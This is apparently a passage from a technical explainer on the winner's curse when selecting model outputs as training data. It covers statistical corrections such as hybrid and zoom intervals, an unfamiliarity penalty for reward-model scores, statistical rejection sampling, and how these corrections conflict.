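| 0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 2.7 |
| 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 2.9 | −3.8 |

A clear winner needs almost no correction, but in a close race the corrected value can be absurdly low, because an estimate just above the cut-off is compatible with almost any low true value. Andrews and colleagues therefore recommend a hybrid method by default. It first builds a wide interval valid for all the options together, then applies the conditional correction within it. In this example, the hybrid estimate couldn't fall below about 0.

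In the neighbourhood study, the uncorrected estimate of the selected neighbourhoods' average effect on children's later income was a gain of 12.3 percentile points, with a confidence interval 1.1 points wide. The hybrid estimate was 10.3, with an interval 3.6 points wide, and the conditional estimate was 8.2, with an interval 21.5 points wide. Most of the gain was real, but the researchers knew its size much less precisely than the uncorrected interval implied.

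In the job-training data, by contrast, the corrections changed the best site's estimate by at most $3, because that site was so far ahead of the others. It had raised earnings by more than $6,500, but when its programme was copied at 12 other sites, the average effect was −$1,135. Something other than the winner's curse must explain that gap. Likewise, when a student model disappoints after training on highly rated outputs, the winner's curse may not be the reason.

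*A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) proposes the zoom correction, which works even if the errors aren't normal or are related in unknown ways. It allows for error mainly in the options that could plausibly be the best. For 18 checkpoints with normal errors, a 90% interval that protects against every possible winner extends 2.77 standard errors either side of the estimate, while an uncorrected one extends 1.64. The zoom interval narrows from the first width toward the second as the winner's lead grows. In the simplest version, the lower end starts to move in only when at least one checkpoint trails the winner by more than 11 standard errors, so this version offers no improvement in a typical comparison. The method also covers the top k options and options that nearly won.

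These methods suit choices among a few well-measured options, such as checkpoints, filters or generators. In the APO experiment, for example, the headline gain of 7.65 points came from the best of 18 checkpoints on the June benchmark, while the average gain across them was 2.9 points. For a file of thousands of winners, each with a single noisy score, an interval for each winner would be too wide to help, so shrinkage or a fresh judge is more practical.

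Andrews, Bowen and colleagues (2022) point out in *Inference for Losers* that low-ranked options tend to be better than their estimates suggest. Since winners tend to be overestimated, the measured gap between a winner and a loser tends to be too large. Under the normal model, the true gap is on average h times the measured one, which matters to a developer who keeps only pairs with a large measured gap.

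### Penalising unusual answers

Better estimates don't help if the top-scoring answer is the wrong choice. Yu and colleagues, who documented the decline in accuracy with 512 candidates, change how the answer is selected. Their method, called caution, subtracts a penalty from the score of any answer that appears unlike the reward model's typical inputs.

To measure unfamiliarity, they train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on ordinary answers from the generator. The prediction error is low for answers like those and high for strange ones. The corrected score is

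reward − λ × prediction error,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training the small network takes prompts and samples but no human labels, and scoring an answer costs roughly twice as much as before. The table shows accuracy when each method chose among 512 answers.

| Questions | Reward only | Reward and penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
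| BigBench-Hard | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty more than made up for the accuracy lost to large batches, raising accuracy above the 79.3% peak reached with the reward model alone. Yu and colleagues give an example of a long, wrong answer with many steps that the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 but that fell to 996th with the penalty.

On the two harder sets, the penalty alone worked best, so the developer would have done better to ignore the reward model and pick the most ordinary answer. The penalty transferred better than the reward model did, even though it had been trained only on GSM8K prompts. But the penalty can't fix a bad reward model, and when the reward model is this bad, the developer probably shouldn't use its top-ranked answers as demonstrations.

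These tests concern answers given directly to a user, not training examples. In training, preferring ordinary answers would also make the generator's most common habits even more common.

### Sampling toward a stated target

Best-of-n's only explicit target is the highest score. In *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) start from a target distribution, the optimal one for RLHF, and choose a sampling rule that produces it. Accepting outputs with the probability given earlier, exp((r(y) − r_max)/β), produces this distribution exactly.

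Nobody knows the highest possible reward, so Liu and colleagues use the highest in a batch:

1. Draw 64 outputs for a prompt and score them.
2. Accept each output with the probability above, taking r_max from the outputs not yet accepted.
3. Set the accepted outputs aside, update r_max and repeat until there are eight.

Suppose good, middling and bad answers in the running example have rewards of 2, 1 and 0.

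| β | Good | Middling | Bad | Share accepted | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13% | 53% | 34% | 78% | 53% |
| 1 | 30% | 54% | 16% | 34% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 39% | 4% | 17% | 80% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 95% |

As β approaches 0, the rule keeps only the top-scoring outputs, which is what developers usually mean by rejection sampling. A larger β suits a less reliable reward model. In a test on summaries of Reddit posts with β set to 0, 0.05, 0.5 and 5, a value of 0.5 gave better results than keeping only the top-scoring outputs, even when the reward model itself was used to judge them.

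Liu and colleagues paired the accepted outputs, ranked each pair with the reward model and trained on the pairs with DPO's loss, rather than running SFT on the outputs. Comparing this with the same procedure on ordinary samples from the starting model isolates the effect of the sampling rule. A PaLM 2 model preferred the student's summaries to the reference summaries 71.9% of the time with the new rule and 69.0% without it. For dialogue, the figures were 41.0% and 39.6%. The difference was larger when people compared summaries from three students. They chose the student trained with the new rule 48% of the time, the one trained on ordinary samples 10% of the time, and the one trained on the original human comparisons 21% of the time.

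The students had 770 million parameters. When the PaLM 2 model judged an 11-billion-parameter student, the gains were similar or larger for dialogue but smaller for summaries. Statistical rejection sampling also doesn't remove the winner's curse. A larger β makes the developer rely less on the scores, but if the errors are normally distributed, the share of the measured advantage that is real equals the reliability for any value of β.

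### Where the corrections conflict

Weights, pass marks, penalties and acceptance rules all multiply the probability of an output by some number, so none of them can produce an answer that the generator never writes. New answers have to come from another source, such as an expert, another generator or an editor who improves the winner. Iterative Label Refinement also uses more than one source, since it compares its model's proposals with text that people wrote.

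The corrections also interfere with one another. A strict pass mark improves absolute quality but leaves mostly answers to easy prompts. Suppose half of the prompts are easy, with a 60% chance that any one answer passes, and half are hard, with a 5% chance. If a perfect judge picks the better of two answers, the winner passes on 84% of easy prompts and 10% of hard ones. If only passing winners are kept, easy prompts supply 90% of the training examples. The remaining answers are also less varied, and any habit that good answers share becomes nearly universal.

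The developer could draw more answers to the hard prompts. Giving them the same 84% chance of a passing answer as the easy prompts would take 36 draws instead of 2. But this makes the winner's curse worse. If the grader passes every good answer and mistakenly passes 5% of the bad ones, 3% of the passing answers to easy prompts are bad, compared with 49% for hard prompts. A stricter grader for the hard prompts would help, but it would require even more draws.

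Correcting for a trait can undo the selection for quality. In the experiment by Hahm and colleagues, the good answers mentioned "AI" and the poor ones didn't. Weighting the preferred outputs to make "AI" rarer would mostly have made good answers rarer. The developer would need good answers without the word, but the generator seldom wrote any.

Finally, every correction reduces the effective amount of data. Of 1,000 winners from the mixture of easy and hard prompts, 469 meet the pass mark. Weighting these to restore the original balance of prompts makes them equivalent to 175 equally weighted examples. If lists are equally common on easy and hard prompts, also weighting lists down from 55% to 20% reduces this to 117.
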